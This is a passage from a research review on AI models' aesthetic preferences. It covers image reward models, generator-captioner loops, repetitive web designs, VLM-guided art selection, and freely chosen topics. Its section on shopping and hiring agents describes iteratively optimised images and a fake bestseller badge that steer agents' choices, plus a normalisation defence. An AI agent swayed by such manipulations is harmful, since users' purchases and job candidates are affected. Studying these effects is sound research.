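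These results partly address the problem about artists' names. The original FLUX.1-dev could reduce the attractiveness of its pictures more than DanceFlux did, so tuning must have suppressed or damaged that ability. DanceFlux's style therefore persists against instructions, as a preference would, though a damaged ability would have the same effect. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1 on HPSv3, so it has an attractive default, but unlike DanceFlux, it largely drops that default on request.

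Guo and colleagues then tested the reward models themselves. They gave each one a request for an ugly picture, along with both pictures, and checked whether the picture that better fitted the request got the higher score. With HPSv3 it did in only 38.1% of cases, compared with 56.5% for HPSv2.1 and 85.1% for PickScore. CLIP and BLIP, which match pictures to text without any training on preferences, reached 91.3% and 96.5%, so the requests were not too complicated for models of this kind. For one prompt asking for a noisy, poorly lit picture, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that complied and 11.56 to the one that didn't.

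However, the test is one-sided, because the accuracy figures and a related measure in the same results imply that the uglier picture was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten, or more. A model that always chose the uglier picture would have done very well without using the prompt. Running the same test with the original captions would rule out this explanation for a high score. HPSv3's low scores are still informative, because it usually chose the more attractive picture even though the uglier one matched the prompt.

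Guo and colleagues also scored real art. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, more than two standard deviations below Nano Banana's average for ordinary captions. About 10,000 real artworks in many styles scored well below AI-generated pictures. Some reward models scored them lower than the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

These reward models learned mostly from photographs and AI-generated pictures, so they may give paintings low scores because paintings are unfamiliar. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause doesn't matter, because a generator tuned on the scores will move away from such work anyway. This is a good point about the effects, but it doesn't settle whether the scores reflect a taste. About 60% of the training pictures for LAION's predictor came from a photography contest, yet it gave Cortès's paintings a median score of 7.09, so its low scores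 for abstract art can't be due only to unfamiliarity with paint.

Developers could argue that a pleasing default suits most users and that some of the requested qualities are technical faults. Guo and colleagues accept that systems may favour general preferences by default, but argue that an explicit request should override them. They also point out that photographers blur pictures on purpose. Nano Banana supports their case because it can make attractive pictures by default and unattractive ones on request.

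### Pictures passed back and forth

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a vision-language model. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They ran this loop for 100 rounds, without further human instructions, from each of 100 varied starting prompts at seven LLaVA temperature settings, for a total of 700 runs.

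The pictures drifted far from their starting points. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, passed through people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Hintze and colleagues grouped the final descriptions into 12 motifs, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. They call the results "visual elevator music". *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) also found that such loops settle quickly, with successive pictures very similar from about the second round.

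The captioning model influenced the drift much more than the generator did, so the lighthouses and palaces may not be the generator's favourite subjects. Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with four generators and four captioning models. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from one round to the next, while the choice of generator explained 0.2%. One of the generators was a version of Playground made for aesthetic quality, so the generator should have mattered more if aesthetic training caused the drift. However, these figures measure only how far the descriptions moved, and two generators could drift equally far but end up with different subjects.

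The instructions probably contributed too, because Hintze and colleagues told LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms". A plain room described that way 100 times could easily become a palace. The short descriptions also lose most of a picture's detail, so the generator has to fill it in again each round. The number 12 is partly a product of the clustering method, which gave between 14 and 20 groups when the researchers analysed each temperature separately.

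People produce a similar drift. In experiments the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, participants passed stories and pictures along a chain from memory, and the content moved towards what they already expected. By this comparison, the loop reveals what the models have learned is typical, which may differ from what they favour. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, Hintze similarly attributes the drift largely to the training pictures, whose "common denominator" is "what we take pictures of". In some loops of up to 1,000 rounds, a motif lasted for hundreds of rounds and then suddenly gave way to another, so even the end points are not completely stable.

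### Whose taste it is

If a generator's style comes from ratings, the preference might belong to the raters or developers instead of the model. Two examples support this view. Taylor and colleagues found that Schuhmann gave the three sets of ratings equal weight in training because that suited his "subjective taste". HPSv3's developers accepted only raters who agreed closely enough with professional artists, and kept only pairs of pictures on which raters agreed with more than 95% confidence. People agree very little about art, so this filtering removes most of what distinguishes one person's taste from another's.

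Developers can also replace one taste with another. Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, worked with Krea AI on a version meant to avoid the oversaturated "AI look". Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated". The model followed the ugly requests better than FLUX.1-dev did, though it also started from a version of FLUX without the usual tuning.

The objection is largely right for a reward model, which is meant to predict what people like. Its predictions can still be wrong, as they often were for designers' choices between posters and logos.

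A tuned generator, by contrast, can end up with a style that its raters don't share. Tuning can make it always follow a preference that has only a 60% majority, and people may not like the glossy pictures that result. DanceFlux also keeps its style when the user asks for another, so it isn't predicting what that user wants. The generator learned its style from ratings, but people also learn their tastes from parents, teachers and critics, and we still call those tastes their own.

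Whose taste a generator's style reflects makes little difference to predicting what it will draw, but matters more for deciding who is responsible for the style and how to change it. If the problem is the raters' taste, developers should recruit different raters or stop discarding disagreement among them, but new raters won't be enough if tuning exaggerates their taste. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the tuning method greatly affects the range of styles. Starting from the same generator and reward model, four tuning methods produced style ranges from 0.044 to 0.253, some narrower than the original generator's and some wider.

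Ownership also affects how to count the evidence. If five generators all favour glossy, sunlit pictures because their developers tuned them on the same reward model, they count as one piece of evidence about taste rather than five. The four generators Peng and colleagues tested had different defaults, from FLUX.2's warm backgrounds to Qwen-Image's dark green ones, so they can't all have learned the same style. But the experiment doesn't show whether those differences come from ratings, the training pictures or the way each generator works.

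## Interfaces and artworks made or selected by models

A language model can design a web page by writing its code. The brief usually specifies the page's purpose and required content, so the model has to choose the layout, colours and typefaces. Many of these models can also look at finished pages and choose between them, so an experimenter can compare the pages a model makes with the ones it picks.

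### Fifteen models and 160 briefs

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models' designs vary. The researchers work for Kombai, which sells AI tools for interface design. They wrote 80 tasks, each for two kinds of business, which made 160 briefs. One brief asks for a mortgage application page for a brand called Hearthline and gives a few facts, such as the borrower's name and the price of the house. No brief mentions visual style. Fifteen models each designed a page for every brief, in a fresh conversation each time.

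Human designers worked from the same briefs. They could browse public galleries such as Behance, and they adapted designs they found there.

Rusia and colleagues checked each page against a list of requirements. The mortgage page has 18. For example, the purchase price must appear as exactly $420,000, and any loan amount shown must equal the price minus the down payment. On average, the 15 models met between 93.4% (MiniMax M3) and 99.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) of the requirements, and the human designs met 98.0%.

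Similarity is harder to measure, because two pages can have the same design but different words and pictures. Rusia and colleagues divided each page into parts, such as navigation bars and tables, and ran a picture of each part through image encoders. They then trained an extra step on pictures of the same part before and after an edit. It learned to treat new wording, colours or spacing as minor changes, and deleted or reordered items as major ones. To compare two pages, a program matched their most similar parts, left parts without a good counterpart unmatched, and gave more weight to large parts that are visible when the page opens. The final score was:

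S = 0.9 × S(layout) + 0.1 × S(colour)

Two identical pages have an S of 1, and the distinctiveness of a pair is 1 − S. To check the score, three reviewers compared two pairs of pages at a time and chose the pair whose pages were more alike. The score matched their choice in 82.5% of the cases with a clear human answer, and the reviewers agreed with one another 85% of the time.

| Pages compared | Average distinctiveness |
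|---|---|
| Two models from different companies, same brief | 0.592 |
| A person and a model, same brief | 0.764 |
| One model, same task for two businesses | 0.581 |
| Human designs, same task for two businesses | 0.902 |
| One model, two unrelated tasks | 0.811 |

The pages made by models resembled one another more than they resembled pages made by people. Using a different company's model changed the design about as little as changing the kind of business the page was for.

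The figure of 0.902 probably exaggerates the difference between people and models. The two human designs for a task may come from different people who adapted different references, while each model's two designs come from the same model. A designer with a strong personal style might score much lower. Rusia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much a single designer repeats themselves. They also didn't compare two human designs for the same brief, so we don't know how much those would differ.

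Distinctiveness isn't always a sign of creativity. Rusia and colleagues later added 18 models, most of which scored lower on the requirements. Seed 1.6 Flash scored 0.810 for originality (average distinctiveness from other companies' models), higher than the human designs, but met only 73.7% of the requirements. Some of its originality probably came from missing or broken parts.

The score also measures little of how the pages look. Colour counts for only a tenth of it, and the encoders were trained to ignore colour when comparing layouts. Two pages with the same layout but completely different colours should therefore differ by at most about 0.1. The benchmark is good evidence that models repeat layouts, but we need other evidence to know whether they repeat colours and typefaces.

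### The Claude aesthetic

In 2026, Kyle Chayka of the *New Yorker* described a look that was spreading with Claude Design, an Anthropic tool in which Claude makes web pages and slides. In his description, quoted in the blog post *The Claude Aesthetic*, the backgrounds are beige or cream with rusty orange accents. Large headings are in serif type, often with words italicized for emphasis. Subheadings have widely spaced letters, and many pages have a bar of text like a news channel's ticker.

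Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, describes nearly the same "default house style" of cream backgrounds, serif typefaces such as Fraunces and Playfair, italic accents, and terracotta or amber highlights. Anthropic says this style works well for hospitality businesses and portfolios but poorly for dashboards, financial technology and healthcare. Muzli's *Claude Design, One Week In* attributes the same look to the previous version, Opus 4.7.

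Claude's default style used to be different. Rajasekaran (2025) reported in *Prompting for frontend aesthetics*, an Anthropic guide from October 2025, that Claude often produced simple designs with white and purple backgrounds. The guide told developers how to avoid this and listed more interesting typefaces, including Playfair Display and Fraunces, which are both part of the later house style. The overlap could be a coincidence, or later training may have favoured pages like those Anthropic recommended.

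The orange accent also suggests that some of the style comes from Anthropic. Skill Store 33's *Design distinctive, non-templated web UI with intentional typography and palette* reprints instructions for designing pages, in which Anthropic warns Claude that the accent is often close to the colour of Claude's own interface. Anthropic's branding also includes a slightly brown background that, according to a design professor quoted in *AI Has Come for Serif Fonts*, imitates the page of a book. If the default comes from the brand, training somehow passed on a choice made by Anthropic's designers.

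Telling the model to avoid the look doesn't work well. According to Anthropic, instructions such as "don't use cream" usually make Claude Opus 4.8 switch to another fixed palette instead of varying its designs. A similar problem appears in Rajasekaran's prompt for avoiding generic designs, which includes a warning that the model still tends to pick the typeface Space Grotesk.

Anthropic recommends two other methods. The developer can specify an alternative in detail, including the exact colours and corner roundness, and the model will follow it closely. Or the developer can have the model propose four visual directions and ask the user to pick one before it builds anything. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* recommends the second method for variety, because developers can't change that model's temperature.

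The instructions reprinted by Skill Store 33 add a review step. Claude first writes a short plan for the colours, typefaces and layout, then considers whether it would have produced much the same plan for a similar brief, and revises any part that seems generic. The instructions also list other common looks, such as a near-black background with one acid-green accent, and describe them all as "defaults rather than choices".

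### Likely designs and preferred designs

Is a default a preference? When a model writes a page, it picks each piece of code according to how probable that piece is, given the brief and the code so far. When it compares two finished pages, it works out how probable the answers "A" and "B" are. These are different quantities:

P(page | brief) and P("A" | brief, page A, page B)

The vertical bar means "given". The main training doesn't guarantee that the two quantities will agree. A model might write cream pages because its training made cream the most probable way to begin, but choose a blue page when shown both. Post-training can bring them closer if developers reward the model for pages that raters prefer, as they do with image generators.

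When a model switches from cream to another fixed palette, it may be choosing its second-favourite, but it could just as easily be using the second most probable one. Suppose a model makes 60% of its pages cream and 30% slate blue, and the other 10% use a wide range of colours. If the developer rules out cream and the other colours keep their relative proportions, 75% of the pages (30/40) will be slate blue.

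The benchmark results suggest that at least some models reuse layouts of their own, rather than all reproducing the most common kind of web page. If they all did that, the models that repeat themselves most should also be the most like other models. But GPT-6 Astra varied its designs least between businesses, at 0.472, and had the highest originality score of the 15 models, 0.646. Across all 15 models, the two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.13. OpenAI's three models were the three most repetitive, so the repetition may come from how OpenAI trains them.

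A model's usual layout could still be just a very probable output. Rusia and colleagues note that most researchers blame post-training for the sameness of models' outputs. They also cite Fortier and colleagues (2026), who argue that the sameness may begin in pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting likely text. Either explanation could be true even if the model doesn't favour its usual design when it sees alternatives.

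Anthropic's method of asking for four design directions could be adapted to test Claude's preferences. Claude can evidently produce other designs when asked, so the experimenter could build all four and have Claude, instead of the user, choose between them. The pages should differ only in colours and typefaces, with the same layout and text. Claude should see them as screenshots in a fresh conversation, two at a time and in both orders. If it saw the code, it might choose the version it would have been most likely to write, which would again confuse what it prefers with what it tends to produce.

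How to interpret Claude's choice also depends on the brief. If Claude chose the cream page for a hotel, it might only be judging that cream suits hotels. A preference for the look would be more plausible if it also chose cream for a hospital dashboard, where Anthropic considers the style a poor fit. If it chose cream no more often than the other palettes, the house style would be a habit in how Claude writes pages rather than a preference.

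### A model that chooses which drawings survive

Some artists already let models make choices in their work. For a 2025 exhibition in London, William Latham, Stephen Todd and Dylan Banarse had Google's Gemini select which computer-generated forms would go on to evolve. Krol and McCormack (2026) studied this kind of selection more closely in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*.

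The drawings come from an artist's program that imitates a harmonograph, a 19th-century device that draws looping patterns with swinging pendulums. The program has 17 adjustable settings, which allow far more drawings than the artist could look through. The search begins with 26 drawings. A small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, compares them in pairs, and a rating system similar to those used in chess turns the results into a ranking. Higher-ranked drawings are more likely to become parents. Each new drawing mixes the settings of two parents, with more weight on the higher-ranked one, and each setting has a 10% chance of a random change. The model then compares the new drawings, and the cycle repeats.

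The artist found that after several generations the search often drifted towards drawings that were too dark and dense. Telling the model to avoid dense drawings didn't fully solve the problem.

Repeated selection can turn a slight preference into a drift like this. Suppose half of the drawings are dense, and the model picks the dense one in 60% of pairs that contain one of each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that only the winners of random pairs reproduce and that their offspring look like them. If p is the share of dense drawings in one generation, the share in the next is:

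p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

The first term covers pairs in which both drawings are dense, and the second covers mixed pairs. The share of dense drawings rises from 50% to 55% after one generation, 74% after five, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. A test on only a few pairs could easily miss a 60% preference, but almost all the drawings would be dense by the end of the search.

Krol and McCormack also compared the model's choices with the artist's. The artist made 1,500 comparisons to rank 100 drawings, some chosen by hand and some random. The model's ranking correlated with the artist's at 0.80, but the overlap between their top tens works out to one drawing, which is the average for two random lists of ten. Their top twenties shared about nine, compared with four by chance. The model could therefore separate good drawings from the messy ones that the program often produces at random, but it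 was poor at identifying the artist's favorites.

The difference between the model's taste and the artist's matters more in a search over several generations than in a single round of judging. Early on, the model only has to reject poor drawings, and it agrees with the artist about those. After a few generations most of the poor drawings are gone, so the model has to choose among good ones, which is where it and the artist disagree most.

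An aesthetic score called CLIP-IQA did about as well as the vision-language model at matching the artist's ranking. It uses an encoder to measure whether a picture is closer to the phrase "good design" or "bad design". Its correlation with the artist's ranking was 0.79, and its top-ten overlap was the same as the model's. It ranked the 100 drawings in under a second, while the model took about 16 minutes to compare all 4,950 pairs.

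The two methods differed more when the artist tried to steer them. Changing CLIP-IQA's phrases to "insect-like form" and "not insect-like form" produced nothing that looked like an insect and gave results much like those for "good design". The vision-language model followed its prompt better and found several drawings that resembled butterflies, so the artist preferred it despite its drift towards dark drawings. However, asking it to act as an art critic generally worked better than asking for a particular shape.

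The model's choices also depended on the prompt, which normally asked it to describe both drawings and give a reason before choosing. Without that step, the correlation between its ranking and the artist's fell from 0.80 to 0.64, and the overlap between their top twenties fell to about one drawing. At least one of the model's two rankings must therefore depend heavily on the procedure, which weakens the case that it has a single stable taste in drawings.

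The evidence for the drift is one artist's impressions of one program, and the model may not be the only cause. Repeatedly mixing and altering the settings might produce darker drawings no matter which ones are selected. Krol and McCormack don't report a search with random selection, which would show how much the drawings darken without the model's choices.

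## How the look of a picture changes an agent's purchase or hire

An AI agent built on a vision-language model may look at the seller's chosen photograph of a frying pan before buying the pan for a user. If a more attractive photograph of the same pan makes the agent more likely to buy it, the look of the picture has affected the purchase, even though the user didn't ask the agent to consider looks.

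*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested this with nine vision-language models on four tasks: recommending a product, a house or a hotel, and choosing a job candidate to hire. Each task had 100 pictures. The products came from Amazon's catalogue, the houses had similar prices, the hotel pictures showed rooms and lobbies, and the job candidates were computer-generated people. Models were given two pictures and a question such as "Which one would you recommend buying?", but no prices, reviews or CVs.

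### How the researchers edited the pictures

Cherep and colleagues edited the images with Google's Nano Banana. In the simplest version, they told it to "make this product more appealing to shoppers" and to keep the product itself unchanged. They gave it similar instructions for the other tasks.

They then tried to improve the pictures over many rounds. In their own method, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, compares two edited versions of a picture under three different prompts and explains what would have made it choose the losing version. A language model turns these comments into new editing instructions, the editor applies them, and the best result replaces the losing version. The process ends when the votes are almost evenly split, which took about 17 rounds on average.

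They also adapted two existing methods. The challenger method keeps the best picture so far and tests new edits against it until several in a row fail to beat it. The critic method revises the wording of the editing instruction for 30 rounds and never compares two pictures.

Each test paired pictures of different items, such as an edited photograph of one backpack and the original photograph of another. Over many pairs, the differences between the backpacks average out. If edited pictures still win more than half the time, the editing must be responsible. Cherep and colleagues describe this with a utility U for each picture:

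P(picture a over picture b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(a) − U(b)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, where U, a picture's utility, is the logarithm of its strength. A picture that beats a rival 70% of the time has a utility 0.85 higher than the rival's.

### How much the edits changed the choices

The simple request raised a picture's chance of being selected by about 20 to 40 percentage points. The contest and challenger methods often added another 10 to 30 points, while the critic method sometimes added almost nothing.

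The table shows the results of the contest method on all four tasks. Each figure is the share of pairs that a picture won against pictures from the other two columns, so each row averages about 50%. The last row is for people who made the same kind of choice.

| Chooser | Original | Simple request | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL 235B | 22% | 57% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 57% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 53% | 72% |
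| Gemini 3 Pro | 27% | 53% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 56% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 54% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 56% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 54% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 57% | 67% |
| People | 29% | 59% | 66% |

All nine models chose optimised pictures more often than originals. Editing affected Qwen-3-VL the most and GPT-5.2 the least, but even GPT-5.2 chose optimised pictures about twice as often.

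Cherep and colleagues looked for what the edits had in common by having models describe how each picture had changed and group the descriptions into themes. The hotels gained warm lamps, indoor trees, velvet chairs and well-dressed guests. The houses gained sunset skies, lit windows and flower beds, and lost their power lines and parked cars. Products moved from white backgrounds to kitchens and gardens, often in golden light. The job candidates now smiled, wore business suits and appeared in offices.

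These themes seem to affect the choices. When the researchers combined them into a single editing instruction and applied it to new pictures, the results beat those from the simple request in three of the four tasks. The exception was products, probably because a setting that suits a backpack doesn't suit a bed. Each instruction combined several themes, so the test doesn't show whether the light, the plants or the furniture mattered most.

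### Where people and models differ

In all, 154 people took part in three experiments. In the first, 64 people chose between original, simply edited and optimised pictures. They chose the originals about 30% of the time and the optimised pictures 62 to 68% of the time, depending on the method. Edits to pictures of job candidates affected people's choices most, and edits to pictures of products affected them least.

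People and models therefore seem about equally sensitive to the edits, though the models' figures may be slightly inflated by comparison. Cherep and colleagues showed models each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the answer changed, whereas the human results include every answer. Suppose a chooser consistently picks the edited picture in 60% of pairs and the original in 20%, and wavers in the other 20%. The edited picture wins 70% of the time if each wavering pair counts as half a win, but 75% if those pairs are discarded.

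The second human experiment fits less well than the earlier results with the explanation that a model simply predicts which pictures people will like. Cherep and colleagues had 50 people and all nine models compare the final pictures from the three methods. All nine models put the critic method's pictures last, choosing them 13 to 31% of the time. Qwen-3-VL, for example, chose the contest's pictures 77% of the time and the critic method's 13%. People chose the contest's pictures 52% of the time and the critic method's 51%. Fifty people are too few to detect a small difference, but a gap as large as the models' would have been obvious.

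The models therefore share a preference that people don't seem to have. Gemini 3 Flash judged the pictures during optimisation, but models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba have the preference too, so it isn't specific to Gemini. By contrast, noise-like images optimised for one model had little or no effect on others.

It is unclear which qualities of a picture the models prefer. The contest's hotel pictures tended to have gold columns, deep emerald and plants on the ceiling, while those from the critic method tended to have beige, cream and soft cushions. The models may like lavish pictures more than people do, or they may treat each added luxury as a reason to book.

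### Beauty or evidence of quality

A preference for the edited pictures is aesthetic only if the models favour them for how they look. Many of the edits also changed what the customer appeared to be getting. Some added swimming pools and outdoor kitchens to houses, and others opened wallets to show cash and credit cards. A buyer who wants a pool has a good reason to choose the house with one, however it looks. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such pictures may be partly rational.

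To check that the objects stayed the same, they asked people to match 400 originals with their optimised versions, and both raters mismatched only 11. But people could still match a house to its original if it had gained a pool, so the check doesn't rule out changes to the objects themselves.

The hotel choices may reveal little about what the models themselves prefer. An agent that recommends a hotel to a client should consider what the client will enjoy, and most people enjoy attractive rooms. Jee and Shaw found that models ranked films quite differently when asked to recommend them than when asked for their own preferences.

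Changing a picture can suggest quality even when the product stays the same. Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, photographed a gold-tone necklace that cost $2.43 and asked models to estimate its price. GPT-5.6 estimated about $31 when the necklace lay flat, $61 when it was worn with a blazer in a wood-panelled room, and $129 when it was worn at a party. The four models that reliably answered questions about the photographs priced the necklace 1.9 to 3.3 times higher in the blazer picture than in the flat one.

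Much of this effect occurs even without images. When Lee replaced the photographs with written descriptions, all six models priced the necklace at least twice as high in the formal setting as in a recycling yard. The descriptions also differed in a few details of the jewellery, and Lee tested only one necklace, with about ten sessions per condition. Still, the most likely explanation is that the models associate blazers and panelled rooms with expensive jewellery. A similar association could make a frying pan seem better when it is shown in a beautiful kitchen.

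Some image edits have even less to do with beauty. In an experiment in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a fake bestseller badge in a product photograph shifted an agent's choice between packs of Diet Pepsi.

### Faces and hiring

In the hiring task, suits and offices could suggest that a candidate is professional. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) isolated facial appearance more carefully, using photographs of 462 people in the same clothes against a plain background. Seven small open-weight models were shown each person with and without a beauty filter. For each picture, a model had to choose between two answers, such as "confident" or "insecure".

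On average, the filter made a statistically significant difference to the models' answers on 86.2% of the 91 questions, which covered jobs, traits and personal circumstances. In 94.8% of the relevant questions, the models attributed good traits more often to the more attractive faces, which psychologists call the halo effect. These percentages count the questions that showed an effect and don't measure how large the effects were.

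This is good evidence that a face's attractiveness can affect a model's judgement. But the models were drawing a conclusion about the person's character rather than their looks. A recruiter who thinks attractive people are more competent has a bias about competence, whether or not the recruiter also enjoys looking at them.

Forcing models to choose may exaggerate the problem. Cherep and colleagues required models to pick a candidate from photographs alone, while *FairLens* (2026), a test of how models judge people from pictures, lets them answer "cannot tell".

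Human recruiters may not be a safe alternative. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 570 Americans rate job applicants. Those who had first seen attractive AI-generated faces rated the same real candidates lower, but retouched photographs of real people had no such effect.

### When the agent can also read the page

Shopping agents usually see more than a photograph of an item. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, tested four agents on copies of pages from Amazon, eBay, two travel sites and a news site. They changed the appearance of the first item on each page and counted how often the agents clicked on it. Blurring only the item's picture rarely made much difference, but blurring the whole listing, including the text, greatly reduced clicks, so the agents seem to have relied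 mainly on the text. One exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, whose clicks fell from 32% to 6 or 7% after slight blurring of the picture. Stronger blurring did not reduce its clicks further, which is hard to explain.

A brightly coloured background raised clicks by 11.7 percentage points on average. The agent built on GLM-4.1V clicked on the item 28% of the time with its ordinary background, 77% with a green one and 6% with a purple one. This looks like a colour preference, though dark text may have been harder to read on the purple. Bright colours can also draw attention to an item without making it more attractive.

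In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) tested newer models on pictures of supermarket shelves. The models' preferences among the pictured products correlated at only 0.56 to 0.60 with their preferences among the same products in a text list. So the packs influenced the choices, although a pack carries product information as well as a design. When the prompt described a need that only one product met, the models chose that product on 90 to 96% of shelves. Appearance probably matters most when several products suit the request equally well.

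Price and ratings can also dominate an agent's choice. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), an earlier paper by Cherep and others, Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper of two products by 93 percentage points when their ratings matched. The models in *Visual Persuasion* had only the pictures to choose by, so the effects there are likely to be larger than those on a real shopping page.

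### How to separate taste from inference

An experimenter could photograph the same frying pan four ways, with or without an expensive kitchen behind it and with good or poor lighting and composition. A model that favours the kitchen may be inferring that the pan is of better quality, but a preference for the better composition against both backgrounds is more likely to be aesthetic. Good photography might still suggest a careful seller, so the experimenter should also tell the model that a coin toss decided which pan got which photograph. That should remove any inference about the seller but could leave a taste for the picture.

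The coin toss wouldn't be enough on its own, because models can't always ignore what they're told to ignore. Lee told models to disregard clothing and setting, and only Claude Fable 5 clearly changed its estimates. It had priced the necklace 3.3 times as high in the formal picture as in the recycling yard, and the instruction reduced that ratio to 2.6. The experimenter should therefore also replace the photographs with written descriptions of the same facts. If models choose "a pan in an expensive kitchen" as often as they choose the photograph, the effect doesn't depend on how the picture looks.

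The clearest evidence would come from edits that carry no information about quality, such as making the kitchen wall green or ochre. If a model reliably chose the green version for pans, backpacks and hotel rooms, even when the experimenter changed the wording, a colour preference would be the natural explanation.

The experiment should also measure how strong the preference is. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) did this for sales phrases by raising a product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with an added sentence, whether that sentence was neutral or called the product a bestseller. But the neutral sentence offset a price increase of only 2%, compared with about 13% for the bestseller claim. An agent could likewise choose the product with the more attractive photograph in most equal-price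 comparisons, but be willing to pay only a few cents more for it.

The calculation is simple if price enters the utility formula as a logarithm. Let u be the edited picture's advantage in utility, k the model's sensitivity to price, and g the price increase at which the model chooses either product half the time. Then:

g = e^(u/k) − 1

Suppose an edited picture wins 70% of the time at equal prices, so u is 0.85. The picture is then worth a price increase of about 33% if k is 3, and about 15% if k is 6. These values of k are close to those implied by Kim and colleagues' results for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The same win rate can therefore correspond to quite different price increases in two models.

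Pictures make this measurement harder. When Buecheler and colleagues tried to put a price on a visual cue, they couldn't because the model almost always chose the first option. Kim and colleagues partly solve this problem by estimating the effects of position and answer label separately and subtracting them. They also found that models barely responded to price unless the prompt described a shopper on a budget, so the prompt for this experiment would need to describe such a shopper.

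### Making the pictures alike before the choice

Cherep and colleagues also tested a remedy they call image normalisation. Before the choice, a model lists the differences between the two pictures, and an image editor tries to remove them. After three rounds, the models chose more evenly between original and optimised pictures, but the optimised pictures kept some of their advantage. The models also changed their answers more often when the order changed, as one would expect if the pictures had become harder to tell apart.

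The treatment had a similar effect on people. The researchers showed normalised pairs to 40 people and compared their choices with those of earlier participants who had seen the pictures without it. Their regression gives these rates:

| Task | Optimised picture chosen, no normalisation | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 72% | 57% |
| Houses | 76% | 57% |
| Job candidates | 83% | 58% |
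| Products | 66% | 50% |

Normalisation works partly by changing the original picture. The editor makes the optimised picture plainer, but it also adds some of that picture's features to the original, so both pictures the agent compares may misrepresent the items.

The treatment can also remove useful differences. For hotels, the model's instruction is to find and remove every difference in objects, features and decor. If only one of two hotels has a fireplace in the room, the treatment could hide a good reason to choose between them. A shopping site could avoid this by photographing all products against the same plain background and listing their features in text. An employer can give the agent the CV without the photograph.

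## Agents left free to choose topics and tasks

An agent that buys a frying pan has to consider price, quality and its user's tastes, which limits how much the product photograph can affect its choice. An aesthetic preference should have more influence when nobody needs a particular result. Some researchers have therefore let models talk about anything, wander through a set of rooms, or pick which task to do.

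Most of these experiments test preferences for subjects and kinds of work rather than for beauty. A model that would rather discuss consciousness than fix code has shown an interest, which is different from an aesthetic taste. The experiments are still relevant because they compare what a model says it prefers with what it then does, which few experiments on films or pictures have done.

### What models bring up

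Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, began by giving open-ended prompts to three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One prompt told the model to talk about anything it wanted. Two others asked what it would "most like to talk about or work on" if it could select anything or had complete freedom. Each model answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 1, and another model reduced every answer to five keywords.

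When asked what it would most like to discuss if it could pick anything, Opus 4 mostly named consciousness (74 mentions), understanding (66) and creativity (61). When it was just told to talk, its most common keywords were "liminal" (31) and "spaces" (29), followed by "transitional" and "unsettling", and consciousness wasn't in the top ten. Liminal spaces are in-between places such as empty corridors, though Opus 4 also used the phrase for tidal pools. It wrote about bioluminescence, the light that some sea creatures give off, in about one answer in eight.

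So when Opus 4 could talk about anything, it did not choose the topics it had named as its favourites. The topics it chose are much closer to matters of taste, since eerie places and glowing animals are largely about how things look. Those choices may also reflect the prompt. A model invited to talk about anything needs an interesting opening. When asked what it would most like, it has to describe itself, and post-training may have supplied a standard answer. Opus 4 had no single favourite subject, since even the most common keyword appeared in only about a third of the answers.

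### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung then built a virtual environment of four rooms joined by a hallway. Each room held 20 letters addressed to the model. One room had letters on topics the model had named or raised earlier, another had coding problems, a third had repetitive chores such as making lists, and the last had criticism and belittling remarks. The experimenters changed which room held which letters between sessions.

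Each session began with a tour in which the agent saw the first 25 words of every letter and described each room in a sentence or two. It could then enter a room, read a letter, return to the hallway or wait. It replied to every letter it read, and the program prompted it for a diary entry every 30 seconds. The instructions said only that it was an AI agent reading letters.

Each model had ten sessions under each of three conditions. In the first, it explored freely. In the second, after the agent had read four letters, the program announced entry fees of 20 coins for the favourite topics, 10 for coding or chores, and 2 for criticism. The agent received 200 coins to spend. In the third, the program instead paid the agent 2 coins to enter the favourite topics, 10 for coding or chores, and 20 for criticism.

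Tagliabue and Dung counted letters read, not minutes spent in each room. Some of their reported averages for Opus 4 don't match their session counts, so the figures below come from the counts.

| Model and condition | Favourite topics | Coding | Chores | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, free | 4.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4, entry fees | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Opus 4, entry rewards | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
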